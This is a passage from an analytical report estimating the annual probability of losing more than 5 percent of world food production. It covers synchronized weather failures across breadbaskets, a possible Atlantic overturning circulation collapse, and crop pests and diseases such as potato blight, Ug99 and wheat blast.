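The threshold is mild, so a 1 or 2 percent chance each year that every breadbasket crosses it is less alarming than it sounds. In an average year of the later period, four of the seven wheat regions crossed it. The 21.2 percent chance for rice implies that each of the three regions crossed it in about six years out of ten, since 0.6³ is about 0.216. Many of those years must have had ordinary harvests.

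The number of failing regions is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. If every breadbasket failed for all four crops in the same year, the minimum losses would total about 58 million tonnes, and the world lost nearly that much maize alone in 1988. This minimum assumes that each harvest is only just bad enough to count as a failure and that the rest of the world has a normal year. The probabilities in the table therefore cannot be used as the chance of losing 5 percent of the world's food.

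The links between regions did not change significantly. The risk for wheat, maize and soya rose because the weather within the regions changed, especially through more extreme heat, while rice benefited from changes in sunlight. For wheat, maize and soya, the links made expected losses slightly smaller than they would be if the regions were independent. When Europe has a hot summer, for example, Brazil's maize usually gets plenty of rain, and soya regions in India and Argentina tend to be short of rain in different years. But heat in Europe often coincides with heat in Australia, which exports wheat to Europe.

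Links within a breadbasket are much stronger than links between breadbaskets. The chance that all nine of China's main soya provinces would have too many hot days in the same year rose from 1.2 to 18.4 percent. *Dependency of Crop Production between Global Breadbaskets*, an earlier study of wheat yields by Gaupp, Pflug and colleagues, likewise found that losses in neighbouring states occur together while losses in different breadbaskets are independent.

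This is compatible with the effects of El Niño and stalled jet-stream waves, because they raise the odds of a joint failure for some pairs of regions and lower them for others, and much of this cancels out worldwide. However, a study with only 46 years of data could also miss a link that appears just once or twice in a century.

### Maize in a hotter climate

Past weather may be a poor guide to future harvests if crops respond differently to heat once the climate has warmed. Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues (2018) estimated this effect for maize in *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks*. They kept today's year-to-year swings in temperature, raised temperatures by the projected warming, and used the relation between temperature and yield to estimate how harvests would vary. The four largest exporters supply 87 percent of traded maize. The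 chance that all four lose more than 10 percent of their production in the same year is practically zero today, but it rises to 7 percent a year with 2 °C of global warming and 86 percent with 4 °C.

The same swings in weather cause much larger swings in harvests where summers are already too hot, because yield falls faster the further the temperature rises above the ideal. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal. Where the average summer is ideal, a summer one degree hotter reduces yield by 1 unit. Where the average summer is already two degrees too hot, the loss ranges from 1 unit in a summer one degree cooler than average to 9 units in a summer one degree hotter. This larger variation affects every hot region at once.

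The 86 percent must mostly reflect a permanent drop in average yields, which belongs with slow decline. A loss that occurs in six years out of seven cannot be a shortfall against the trend, because the trend itself would have fallen. The 7 percent at 2 °C is closer to a true shock, but the calculation assumes that plant breeders make no progress on heat tolerance, and Anderson and colleagues note that it leaves out drought. The four exporters grow about half of all maize, so a 10 percent loss in each would remove only about 5 percent of the world's maize and perhaps 1 or 2 percent of its crop calories, though the effect on importers would be much larger.

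### Where the "80 percent this century" comes from

Writers on food catastrophes often quote an 80 percent chance that extreme weather will cause a 10 percent loss of world food production this century. ALLFED credits the figure to a UK government study. *Integrative Risk Management for abrupt catastrophes destroying 10%-20% of global food supply*, by Taylor, Denkenberger and Pearce, cites the main report of the UK–US taskforce, which Rob Bailey, Tim Benton and others wrote in 2015. The figure does not appear in the taskforce's crop annex or in an article about the findings by two of the report's authors.

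In *How do we protect global food supplies from extreme weather?*, Bailey and Benton imagine two real episodes happening in the same year: the American drought of 1988–89, which damaged maize and soya, and the poor wheat and rice harvests of 2002–03. Together these would reduce production of the four crops by 5 to 10 percent. They say such a year would until recently have come once every 100 to 200 years. They expect an event that used to come once every 100 years to come once every 30 years by 2040 and perhaps once every 15 years after 2050.

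The annex gives the losses crop by crop: 12 percent for maize, 8.5 for soya, 6 for wheat and 4 for rice. Applied to today's cereal harvests, that is

0.12 × 1,260 + 0.06 × 800 + 0.04 × 550 = 221 million tonnes,

or 8.5 percent of the 2,610 million tonnes of maize, wheat and rice. The annex's summary rounds these losses to the order of 10 percent for each crop, which is probably where the 10 percent came from, though only maize reaches it.

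The probabilities come from a set of crop models driven by simulated climates. In the climate of the late twentieth century, a 1-in-200-year event reduced the calories from the four crops by about 8.5 percent. (The match with the result above is a coincidence.) Based on these models, a 1-in-100-year loss could become a 1-in-30-year loss by the middle of this century if plants get the full benefit of extra carbon dioxide, which speeds up photosynthesis. If they get no benefit, the same loss would occur more than once a decade after 2050. Challinor and colleagues call this a "first look" and state that nobody had quantified the risk of simultaneous failures in several breadbaskets.

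ALLFED explains that the 80 percent comes from compounding a small annual risk. An event with a chance *p* each year has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of happening at least once in *n* years. Over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, a constant 1 percent a year gives 57 percent, while 1 percent a year until 2040 and 1 in 30 from then on gives 90 percent. An 80 percent chance is therefore reasonable for an event that used to happen once a century.

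In those simulations, a 1-in-200-year event caused an 8.5 percent loss, so a 1-in-100-year event caused a smaller one, and a 10 percent loss was rarer than once in 200 years. Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, took the taskforce to mean that a 10 percent loss from extreme weather has about a 1 percent chance per year. That is at least twice the probability the annex supports for the twentieth-century climate. A more accurate version would reduce the size of the loss, giving an 80 percent chance of losing something like 5 to 8 percent of the four main crops in at least one year this century.

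In another widely quoted scenario from 2015, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, described a year in which a strong El Niño brings drought to India, south-eastern Australia and South-East Asia while floods hit the American Midwest and fungal diseases spread through wheat and soya. World production falls by 10 percent for maize, 11 percent for soya, and 7 percent each for wheat and rice. According to Weather Underground, a weather news site, Lloyd's put the odds significantly above 0.5 percent a year, which implies at least an 18 percent chance over 40 years. The 0.5 percent figure, or one year in 200, is a standard benchmark for testing whether insurers can pay their claims. Lloyd's was saying that the scenario is more likely than the benchmark, without estimating how much more. Some of the damage also comes from plant disease, so the scenario is a poor measure of the risk from weather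 alone.

### Fewer simultaneous failures since 1975

All these estimates rely on models or short records, but the longest record of actual harvests suggests the opposite. Anderson and colleagues collected more than 34,000 yield figures for maize and wheat from 25 countries, going back to 1900, and grouped them into nine breadbaskets for each crop. They held each region's area at its 2005–2010 level, so the results reflect past yields on today's farmland. They defined a major shock as a yield at least 10 percent below expectation.

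| Breadbaskets with a major shock in the same year | Maize | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of nine | 10.3% of years | 18.4% of years |
| At least four | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| At least five | 1.1% | 2.3% |

These percentages are shares of the 87 years from 1931 to 2017, so five or more maize regions failed together once and five or more wheat regions twice. Simultaneous failures declined after 1975 even though damaging weather had become more frequent in the same regions.

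Both findings can be true because Gaupp and colleagues counted bad weather, while Anderson and colleagues counted bad harvests, and farmers have become better at getting a crop through bad weather. Irrigation, fertilizer, pest control and hardier varieties all help. Suppose damaging summers in a region go from one year in ten to one in six, but the chance that such a summer cuts the harvest by 10 percent falls from 80 to 40 percent. Harvest failures then drop from 8 to about 6.7 in a hundred years. If three independent regions all change this way, the chance that they all fail in the same year falls by about 40 percent, because the three probabilities multiply.

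The starting date matters too, because the earlier period includes the American Dust Bowl droughts of the 1930s, which a record starting in the 1960s misses. Fields also received far less fertilizer and irrigation before 1975, so some of the decline reflects a change in farming that regions already using plenty of both cannot repeat.

It is unclear how long better farming can continue to outweigh the effects of worse weather. Warming pushes crops towards temperatures at which each further degree cuts yields sharply, and in many regions irrigation depends on groundwater that is running low. The harvest record is a better guide to the risk than the simulations for the next few years, but may not be by the middle of the century.

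### The 2026 season

A very strong El Niño, which reporters have called "super", developed during 2026. In August, Thukral and Bhardwaj (2026) reported for Reuters in *Decades of farm gains, inventories strengthen food system against 'super' El Nino* that near-record stocks, better farming technology and the rise of exporters such as Brazil and Russia had made the food system more resilient than it was during similar past events.

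The harvest so far supports them. Even if the record cereal crop of 2025 was on trend, and the trend rose by 1.5 percent a year, the 1.7 percent fall that FAO forecast on 4 December would put the 2026 crop only about 3 percent below trend. Grain stocks are at a record high, and FAO's cereal price index fell by 2.8 percent in November as the American maize harvest reached the market.

Rice is the exception. Its price rose by 4.8 percent in the same month as some Asian buyers returned to the market. Torero, FAO's chief economist, said the outlook was relatively encouraging for maize but not for rice. Rice grows mainly in the parts of Asia that El Niño tends to dry out.

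It is too early to say that the food system has coped. El Niño usually peaks around the end of the year, after farmers have harvested most of the northern wheat and maize. Farmers in the southern hemisphere are now sowing maize for the 2027 harvest. FAO expects South African farmers to plant about 10 percent less of it because of El Niño and higher input costs, while prospects in Argentina are strong. Winter wheat in the northern hemisphere is growing in mostly good conditions, but expensive fertilizer and fuel are discouraging farmers in several large producing countries from planting more. Harvests could still fail in 2027, as the world's maize did in the second year of the 1982–83 El Niño.

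A good harvest in 2027 would be weak evidence about the underlying risk. Suppose a 5 percent loss normally has a 1.5 percent chance in any year, and a strong El Niño quadruples that to 6 percent. Then 94 out of 100 strong El Niño years would still pass without such a loss, compared with 98 or 99 if El Niño had no effect. The stocks that cushion a loss were also partly due to luck, since they would be lower without the bumper harvest of 2025 and the disruption of Black Sea exports.

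### The estimate for the comparison

Two independent estimates give a similar chance of a weather-driven loss above 5 percent. The harvest record contains one such year in 63, or 1.6 percent a year. The other estimate uses the taskforce's models of maize, wheat, rice and soya. These four crops supply roughly two-thirds of crop calories, so if other crops do normally, a 5 percent loss overall means a 7.5 percent loss in these four. In the models, an 8.5 percent loss has a return period of 200 years. If losses follow a bell curve, a 7.5 percent loss then has a chance of about 1.2 percent a year. The range in the table is wide because the first estimate rests on a single event and the bell curve is a rough assumption, as real harvest losses have a longer tail than gains.

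| Measure | Extreme weather in several farming regions at once |
|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing more than 5% | About 1.5% now (plausible range 0.5 to 4%), perhaps 3 to 5% by the 2040s. For a loss above 10%, well below 0.5% now |
| Share of production lost in the worst year | Usually 5 to 8% |
| Duration | One harvest year, occasionally two |
| Strength of the evidence | Strong for losses of about 5%, moderate for 5 to 10%, weak above 10% |

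## Abrupt climate change

An abrupt climate change is a shift in a region's climate that takes a few years to a few decades and then persists. Farmers cannot wait for the old weather to return, as they can in a drought.

Steady warming also lowers harvests, but slowly. Hultgren, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, studied six staple crops in 12,658 regions and accounted for how farmers cope with heat. They estimate that each degree of global warming lowers food production by 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4 percent of recommended intake. At today's pace of roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, that is about 0.1 percent of recommended intake a year. According to the Climate Impact Lab, which worked on the study, Hultgren expects global calorie yields to fall by about 24 percent under high emissions. Spread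 over the rest of the century, even that is less than 0.4 percent a year, too slow to count as a shock.

### The ice-core record and the base rate

The best evidence that regional climates can change abruptly comes from Greenland, where snow has built up in layers for more than 100,000 years. The mix of heavy and light oxygen in each layer indicates how cold it was when the snow fell. More than 20 times during the last ice age, temperatures there rose by around 10 °C within decades. These warmings are called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. According to the OECD's 2021 report *Managing Climate Risks, Facing up to Losses and Damages*, the AMOC, the Atlantic current system, abruptly strengthened in each of these events and abruptly collapsed a thousand or more years later.

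Twenty-odd events in about 100,000 years is one every 4,000 to 5,000 years, or a little over 0.02 percent a year. Greenland has had no jump of that size in the 11,700 years since the ice age ended. Applied to that gap, the Poisson calculation used earlier for harvest losses gives a return period of at least 3,200 years. Denkenberger and Pearce put the natural chance of a regional drop of about 10 °C in a decade at 0.01 percent a year, which fits both records. They raise it tenfold, to 0.1 percent a year, to account for human emissions.

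The 0.01 percent figure is a reasonable order of magnitude for the chance of a natural jump somewhere on Earth, but a poor estimate of the danger to farming. The fastest jumps in the Greenland ice were warmings, and coolings generally took longer. Greenland's temperature also swung far more than temperatures at the latitudes where people grow grain. The tenfold increase is a judgement, and the 2016 paper includes no calculation for it. In modern simulations, an AMOC collapse cools northern Europe by several degrees over decades, much more slowly than 10 °C in ten years.

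### How the Atlantic circulation could collapse

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. Around Greenland the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. Global warming makes this water less dense by heating it and by adding rain and meltwater that dilute its salt, so the sinking weakens. A weaker current brings less salt north, which makes the northern water less dense still. Past some point this feedback could keep the decline going even if warming stopped.

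Instruments have measured the current continuously only since 2004. Keating's Carbon Brief explainer, *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?*, gives its average strength as about 17 million cubic metres of water per second and its decline as roughly 1 million per decade. Scientists will need data until at least 2033 to separate the effect of warming from natural swings.

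The OECD team simulated the climate with the current switched off and without global warming. Europe's average temperature fell by 3 to 8 °C and North America's by 1 to 3 °C, while the southern hemisphere changed little. Berlin's climate became most like Stockholm's today, and Paris's most like Copenhagen's. Most of the northern hemisphere also became drier, though North America became slightly wetter.

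For food, the shift in tropical rain may matter more than the cold. The belt of heavy rain near the equator moves south, away from the cooling hemisphere, and weakens the monsoons of India and West Africa. In the OECD simulation, which used one climate model, India lost more than half its rainfall. *Assessing the Risk of Global Catastrophic Food Failure from AMOC Collapse*, a 2025 working paper by Rebecca Frank, cites a comparison of several models in which the Indian monsoon lost 18.8 percent of its rain. That would still hurt Indian farmers badly, but far less than losing half. In the same comparison, the West African monsoon lost 29.1 percent of its rain, the East Asian monsoon, which waters much of China's grain, lost only 3.8 percent, and the South American monsoon gained 43.8 percent.

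A real collapse would happen in a warmer world, and the warming would partly offset the cooling in Europe. According to the OECD, warming would do much less to restore the rain, because the simulated changes in rainfall were similar with and without 2.5 °C of warming.

### What a collapse would do to crops

The most detailed early study covers only Great Britain. Paul Ritchie and colleagues found in 2020 that a collapse would make the growing season 3.4 °C cooler and cut its rainfall by 123 millimetres, more than a quarter. The share of farmland suitable for crops would drop from 32 to 7 percent, at a cost of £346 million a year, according to Farmers Weekly's *Crop yields could plummet if vital ocean current collapses*. Irrigation could make up for the missing rain, but in many places it would cost more than the crops were worth. Britain grows less than 1 percent of the world's cereals, so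 the result is of little use for estimating the effect on world supply.

The claim that an AMOC collapse could eliminate half the world's wheat and maize land comes from the OECD report. The report divided the world's land into a grid and, instead of running a crop model, compared 150 simulated years at each point with the temperature and rainfall that each crop tolerates. A point counted as suitable if more than 90 percent of those years were within the limits. Switching off the AMOC alone removed nearly a quarter of the land suited to wheat and 16 percent of the land suited to maize. Adding 2.5 °C of warming removed about half of what remained, while the area suited to rice grew modestly.

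Tim Lenton, who contributed to the report, told the University of Exeter that the collapse would double the harm that 2.5 °C of warming does to staple crops, which implies that warming alone would cause about half of the combined loss.

The test also covered all land, farmed or not. Jehn, lead author on the crop-shock study, points out in a blog post (Jehn 2026) that most of the places that became unsuitable did not grow wheat or maize. Because the test relied on rainfall, an irrigated field in a dry country could fail it while producing a good harvest. Wescombe and colleagues write that a collapse could eliminate half of the "cultivation zones" for wheat and maize, which presents a result about suitable climates as one about working farms.

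In a working paper, Frank made a first attempt to estimate the lost harvest and put it at about 11 percent. She averaged published regional estimates, weighted by each region's output. These included losses of up to 30 percent in Europe's breadbaskets and 10 percent for Indian rice. Where she found no estimate, she used 5 percent, the fall in global plant growth simulated in a 2002 study. The 11 percent is therefore a rough average of figures from very different methods.

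In 2026 Frank led an ALLFED team that replaced this estimate with a crop simulation. Villellas (2026), in *A simulated AMOC collapse in an unreviewed preprint cut wheat, corn and rice harvests*, describes the method:

1. The team took daily weather records for 2001 to 2020 and repeated them five times to make a century.
2. They ran a climate model with and without an AMOC decline and adjusted the records month by month by the difference between the two runs. The decline was about 60 percent, forced over 50 years in a world 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation, according to Live Science's *'There are no easy answers here'*.
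3. They fed the adjusted weather into a crop model, keeping fields, fertilizer and carbon dioxide at today's levels.

World calories from wheat, maize and rice fell by 5.3 percent. Losses were 16 to 19 percent in Germany and Ukraine, 12.4 percent in Canada and close to 40 percent in marginal northern areas such as Scandinavia. The global loss shrank to 3.3 percent if irrigated fields kept their water supply and reached 13.7 percent if irrigation failed everywhere, a scenario the team considers practically unrealistic.

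The three cereals supply somewhat more than half of all crop calories. If other crops did as badly, the total loss would also be 5.3 percent, and if they were unharmed it would be about 3 percent. The true figure could be higher, because the study's climate model cools cities such as London and Reykjavik by only 3 to 5 °C, while other recent simulations cool the same regions by 7 to 13 °C. It could also be lower, because the study assumes that farmers never change crops or move to better land.

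### How likely a collapse is

Estimates of the risk differ partly because scientists use "collapse" to mean two different things. It can mean the tipping point, when the current enters a decline from which it will not recover for centuries. It can also mean the point when the current has nearly stopped, which modellers often set at a flow of 6 million cubic metres per second and which may come a century or more later.

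The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, concluded in 2021 with medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning current would not abruptly collapse before 2100. Keating describes a 2025 study in *Nature* that supports this. In all 34 climate models tested, the current weakened but kept going under extreme greenhouse gas levels or floods of fresh water, because winds over the Southern Ocean continued to pull deep water to the surface.

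Researchers who estimate when the decline becomes irreversible give much higher odds. *Substantial Risk of 21st Century AMOC Tipping even under Moderate Climate Change* (van Westen, Vanderborght and colleagues, 2024) puts the tipping point at about 3 °C of warming and concludes that the current is more likely than not to tip this century under medium emissions, and at least 90 percent likely to under high emissions. A 2025 study lowered the threshold to about 2.5 °C and found that a collapse could begin as early as 2063. Another study that year continued simulations past 2100 and found an eventual shutdown in 67 percent of runs with very high emissions, 30 percent with medium emissions and 25 percent with low emissions. These percentages are shares of runs from a small set of models. Most of the models leave out meltwater from Greenland, and many make the current more stable than observations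 suggest.

The current may not even have a fixed threshold for collapse. A study by van Westen's group at Utrecht University, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean Collapse* (2026), found that the speed of warming helps determine whether the current survives. If so, the same amount of warming could lead to different outcomes depending on how quickly it happens.

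*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives the best-known and most disputed date for that collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that sea temperatures south of Greenland were swinging more widely and taking longer to recover from each swing, which are both signs that a system is close to tipping. They extrapolated to a collapse around the middle of this century. Jehn notes that slightly different choices in building the temperature record would move the date into the next century. Niklas Boers, who has himself published evidence of such warning signs, told Carbon Brief that the current has become less stable but that nobody can predict when it will tip. He is probably right, because the method infers the state of a whole ocean from a small patch of its surface.

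### Years or a century

The speed of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) matters as much for food as whether it collapses. In a 2015 simulation by Laura Jackson of the UK Met Office and colleagues, the AMOC shut down in 10 to 15 years, but only because they added a large, sudden flood of fresh water. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) added fresh water very slowly, and the collapse took about a century. Jackson now expects a real collapse to take decades or perhaps a century.

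Water could stop sinking in the Labrador Sea, west of Greenland, while it continues to sink elsewhere around Greenland. The OECD team judged this about as likely as not at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming, and noted that its effects could unfold faster than those of a full collapse of the circulation. They compared the resulting climate to the Little Ice Age, the run of cold centuries in Europe that ended in the 1800s. That would be hard on northern farmers but much milder than a full collapse.

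Even a slow collapse would cool Europe by 3 to 8 °C over 50 years, or 0.6 to 1.6 °C per decade. *Adaptation planning in the context of a weakening and possibly collapsing Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2025) describes the projected cooling as much quicker than the warming Europe has seen so far.

### Would farmers have time to adjust?

The 5.3 percent loss is the gap between two climates on unchanged farms, not a shortfall against the trend. Suppose a total loss builds up evenly over a number of years, and farmers elsewhere need about ten years to replace each part of it by planting more land, changing varieties or building canals. The shortfall at any moment is then the part they have not yet replaced:

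shortfall = total loss × (adjustment time / length of the transition).

| Total loss on unchanged farms | Transition of 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% (the team's main estimate) | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 11% (Frank's earlier estimate) | 7.3% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 13.7% (all irrigation fails) | 9.1% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Only a fast collapse with a large total loss would disrupt more than 5 percent of global food production. At the speeds most oceanographers expect, a collapse would slow the growth of production. World cereal output has been growing by roughly 1.5 percent a year, and a loss of 5.3 percent spread over 50 years would reduce that rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

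The ten years is a guess, and probably an optimistic one. Grain farming can move, but in Europe the move took half a century and happened partly because better land elsewhere was more profitable. Farmers in Mediterranean Europe gave up about 12 million hectares of wheat and maize between 1961 and 2017, according to *Climate change and modernization drive structural realignments in European grain production*, while the continent's total grain output rose. For slow warming under high emissions, Hultgren and colleagues project that adaptation and rising incomes will offset only 23 percent of the losses in 2050 and 34 percent by the end of the century. If that is any guide, much of the loss from an AMOC collapse would be permanent, and food would stay scarcer and more expensive even though no single year looked like a shock.

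A slow collapse would also make ordinary bad years worse. If world harvests follow a bell curve and now have a 1.5 percent chance each year of falling more than 5 percent below expectations, lowering the average harvest by 1.1 percent would raise that chance to about 4.5 percent. Over a 50-year transition, the chance of at least one such year would rise from about 53 to 90 percent. The weather would be the immediate cause, so these years count towards the risk of extreme weather. They may well be the most important effect of an AMOC collapse on the world's food supply.

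Individual countries could suffer a shock even if the world did not. When Frank's team assumed that each exporter would cut shipments in proportion to its lost harvest, the worst wheat shortages fell on importers including Guinea, Liberia, Thailand and Spain. Exporters could well cut shipments by more than that proportion. Villellas reports that cereal prices rose by up to 40 percent in the most pessimistic case.

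### The sudden end of solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, most likely by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The particles fall out within a year or two, so if spraying stopped, much of the warming they had offset would return within a decade or two. If one degree returned in ten years, the planet would warm about four times as fast as it does today. By Hultgren and colleagues' estimate, that degree would reduce crop output by calories equal to 4.4 percent of recommended intake. This is a smaller share of crop output, since farmers grow far more calories than people eat, so a 5 percent loss would probably take two or more degrees of returning warming. No programme of that size exists, so the present risk is effectively zero. If one did, any country with suitable aircraft could resume spraying within months,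 so a lasting stop would probably require a war or economic collapse big enough to threaten food supplies by itself.

### The estimate for the comparison

Suppose the AMOC has a 30 percent chance of starting to collapse this century, which is between the IPCC's low odds and van Westen's high ones. Suppose also that one collapse in eight is fast and severe enough to cause a 5 percent shortfall on its own. In the table above, that requires a 15-year transition and a total loss above 7.5 percent. The chance of such a collapse is then just under 4 percent over about 75 years, or an average of 0.05 percent a year. The one-in-eight figure is a guess, and the annual risk is much lower now than it will be late in the century.

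| Measure | Abrupt climate change |
|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing more than 5% | About 0.05% averaged over the century (plausible range 0.01 to 0.2%), close to zero for the next two decades |
| Share of production lost in the worst year | 5 to 9% in a fast collapse, 1 to 3% in a slow one |
| Duration | A decade or more of shortfalls, in a climate that lasts for centuries |
| Strength of the evidence | Weak: one crop simulation of a collapse, and no agreement on its speed or likelihood |

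## Crop pests, diseases and weeds

Insects, fungi, bacteria, viruses and weeds damage every harvest. Pests and diseases alone take between a sixth and a third of the yield of the main crops each year, several times what the world lost in 1988. Yet they almost never cause a disastrous year. Madagascar, where locusts stripped fields across large areas in 2013, is the only country whose worst year Jehn and colleagues traced to a pest.

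### A large loss that hardly changes

The most detailed figures come from an online survey that the International Society for Plant Pathology launched in November 2016. Over three months, 219 crop health experts in 67 countries reported on 137 pests and diseases. Based on their answers, the world loses an estimated 21.5 percent of its wheat yield, 30.0 percent of rice, 22.6 percent of maize, 17.2 percent of potatoes and 21.4 percent of soya beans to these pests and diseases. *Current status and future perspectives of the diagnostic of plant bacterial pathogens* gives the same figures.

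The survey collected judgements, not field measurements. For each pest, an expert chose a band of yield loss, such as 5 to 20 percent, and said how often the loss occurred. The analysts took the middle of the band and multiplied it by the frequency. They then applied two corrections, one for how far the organism spreads and one for whether farmers have resistant varieties or effective pesticides. A disease that takes 12.5 percent every season, spreads widely and meets little resistance comes out at

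12.5% × 1.0 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 8.75%,

which is the survey's figure for sheath blight, a fungal disease, in Chinese rice. The bands are wide, so the totals are approximate. But they are close to Oerke's older estimates for 2001–2003, which relied on pesticide trials and put the losses at 21 percent for wheat, 27 for rice and 21 for maize. Only potatoes differ much, at 32 percent in the older estimates.

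The experts reported that 70 percent of these losses occur every growing season, and only 6 percent occur less often than one season in five. The long-term production trend already reflects normal pest losses, so a country that loses a quarter of its maize to insects and fungi every year shows no shock.

The total loss also combines many small losses. The experts named 31 pests and diseases of wheat, eight of which each destroy more than 1 percent of the world's crop, and heavy losses from one often coincide with light losses from another. Losses tend to be lowest in regions with grain to export. Wheat growers in the American Midwest and Canada lose 17.9 percent of their crop, while farmers on the plains of northern India and neighbouring countries lose about 41 percent each of their rice and maize.

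### How much of a crop would have to fail

Most pests attack one crop or a few related ones, so the damage to the world's food supply depends on that crop's share of all calories. Taking the combined share of maize, wheat and rice as 57 percent and dividing it according to tonnage gives maize 27.5 percent, wheat 17.5 and rice 12. The fraction of a crop that must fail to remove 5 percent of all crop calories is then

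fraction = 5% / the crop's share of calories.

This loss comes on top of the usual one. A wheat field that would yield 100 sacks without pests loses 21.5 to them in a normal year, so the farmer harvests 78.5. For that harvest to fall by 29 percent, to about 56 sacks, pests must take 44 in total, about twice as many as usual. The last column of the table gives the losses that *Biosecurity and Yield Improvement Technologies Are Strategic Complements* estimates would occur if farmers had no controls.

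| Crop | Share of world crop calories | Extra loss that removes 5% of them | Usual loss to pests and diseases | Usual and extra loss combined | Loss with no controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 27.5% | 18% of the harvest | 23% of potential yield | 37% | 58–75% |
| Wheat | 17.5% | 29% | 22% | 44% | 44–54% |
| Rice | 12% | 42% | 30% | 59% | 64–80% |

For wheat to reach its threshold, a single epidemic would have to do as much damage worldwide as losing every pesticide, resistant variety and other control for that crop. The same is nearly true of rice. Maize is more exposed because its threshold is well below the loss farmers would suffer without controls. The comparison is rough because the figures in the last column include weeds, most of which the survey leaves out.

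Maize looks far safer if losses are measured by the calories people eat. It supplied only 5.4 percent of those calories in 2013, against 18.3 percent for wheat and 18.9 percent for rice. To cut them by five percent, 93 percent of the maize crop would have to fail, compared with 27 percent of the wheat crop or 26 percent of the rice crop. Much of a lost maize harvest would come out of animal feed, so it would probably cause less hunger than a wheat or rice failure that destroyed the same number of calories.

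Wheat losses from disease seem to vary from year to year by far less than five percent of global production. *Multi-peril pathogen risks to global wheat production* (Chai, Senay and colleagues, 2022) simulated losses from five fungal diseases: stem rust, leaf rust, stripe rust, fusarium head blight and septoria tritici blotch. The study fitted a curve to recorded American losses from each disease, then drew losses at random from those curves for wheat regions around the world. Average losses were 3.3 percent of world wheat if farmers manage the diseases well and 8.5 percent, or 62 million tonnes a year, if they do not.

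In the worse case, the average loss over 2020–2050 has a likely range of 56 to 70 million tonnes. Losses in single years vary more than this 31-year average. If the years are independent, they should vary about √31, or 5.6, times as much, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 million tonnes, or about 3 percent of the world's wheat. Reaching the threshold for wheat would take an extra loss of about 230 million tonnes.

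### Epidemics and what stopped them

**Potato blight** reached Europe in 1845. It is caused by *Phytophthora infestans*, a fungus-like organism that thrives in cool, wet weather. The disease destroyed roughly a third of Ireland's potatoes in the first year and about three-quarters in the second. Around a million people died, largely because the poorest third of the population ate little else and could not afford the grain that Ireland kept exporting. A dry summer held back the disease in 1847, but it returned the next year. Farmers had no effective treatment until 1885, when French growers began spraying vines with a mixture of copper sulphate and lime that also worked on potatoes. Potatoes now supply 2.2 percent of the calories people eat, so losing the entire crop would not reach the five percent threshold.

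*Biological Control of Plant Diseases* groups the Irish famine with the Bengal famine of 1943, which it attributes to brown spot, a fungal disease of rice. How much the fungus contributed is uncertain. Japan's occupation of Burma had cut off rice imports, and wartime inflation had made food too expensive for rural labourers. In both famines the disease hit a population that depended on one crop and had no money to buy another.

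**Southern corn leaf blight** struck the United States in 1970, and it is the clearest modern case of a uniform crop failing. Seed companies had bred about 80 percent of American maize hybrids from plants with one inherited trait, which stopped them making pollen and saved the cost of removing tassels by hand. The trait also made them highly sensitive to a toxin from a new strain of the blight fungus. The disease spread from the Gulf Coast to the northern states in one summer and destroyed about 15 percent of the national crop. The United States then grew about 40 percent of the world's maize, so the global loss was

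0.15 × 0.40 = 6%,

or a third of what the threshold requires. Even with maize's present share of crop calories, that would be a loss of less than 2 percent. Seed companies still had breeding lines without the trait, and they grew extra seed in warmer places over the winter. The weather in 1971 also favoured the fungus less, and American maize yields set a record.

**Stem rust** of wheat caused frequent epidemics in the United States until about 1960, when resistant varieties brought it under control. Chai and colleagues applied American losses from before and after that date to the whole world. They estimate that the world would lose 1.4 percent of its wheat to stem rust at the earlier rate and 0.1 percent at the later one.

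In 1998 scientists in Uganda found a strain of stem rust, later called Ug99, that could overcome one of the most widely used resistance genes. Most of the world's wheat varieties proved vulnerable in tests. Within a decade the strain had reached Yemen and Iran, but it caused no loss large enough to show in world wheat output. Distance and dry weather slowed its spread, and breeders had time to release varieties with other resistance genes. Stem rust is still the most damaging wheat disease in sub-Saharan Africa, where the experts in the 2016 survey put the loss at 8.9 percent.

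**Wheat blast** has spread more slowly still. *Threats Posed by the Fungal Kingdom to Humans, Wildlife, and Agriculture* dates its first description to Brazil in 1985 and treats it as a warning about global trade without strong plant health laws. The fungus appeared in Bangladesh in 2016, where it infected about 15,000 of the world's roughly 240 million hectares of wheat, and some fields lost most of their grain. Blast needs warm, wet weather when the wheat is flowering, which most of the main wheat regions do not have. Breeders have found a stretch of chromosome from a wild grass that gives wheat partial protection.

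### What a worldwide epidemic would need

An epidemic would cross the threshold only if three conditions held at once: farmers on several continents were growing varieties with the same weakness, the organism reached them within a season or two, and no resistant seed or effective pesticide was ready. The 1970 blight spread quickly through varieties with a shared weakness, but only within one country, and a remedy already existed. Varieties vulnerable to Ug99 were grown over a much larger area, but the disease spread too slowly.

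Climate would do little to stop a fungal epidemic in wheat from spreading. Chai and colleagues estimate that more than half of the world's wheat area suits all five of the fungi they studied and that only 11 percent suits none. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because wheat ripens around the middle of the year in the northern hemisphere and near the end in the southern, and an epidemic has to build up again in each new crop.

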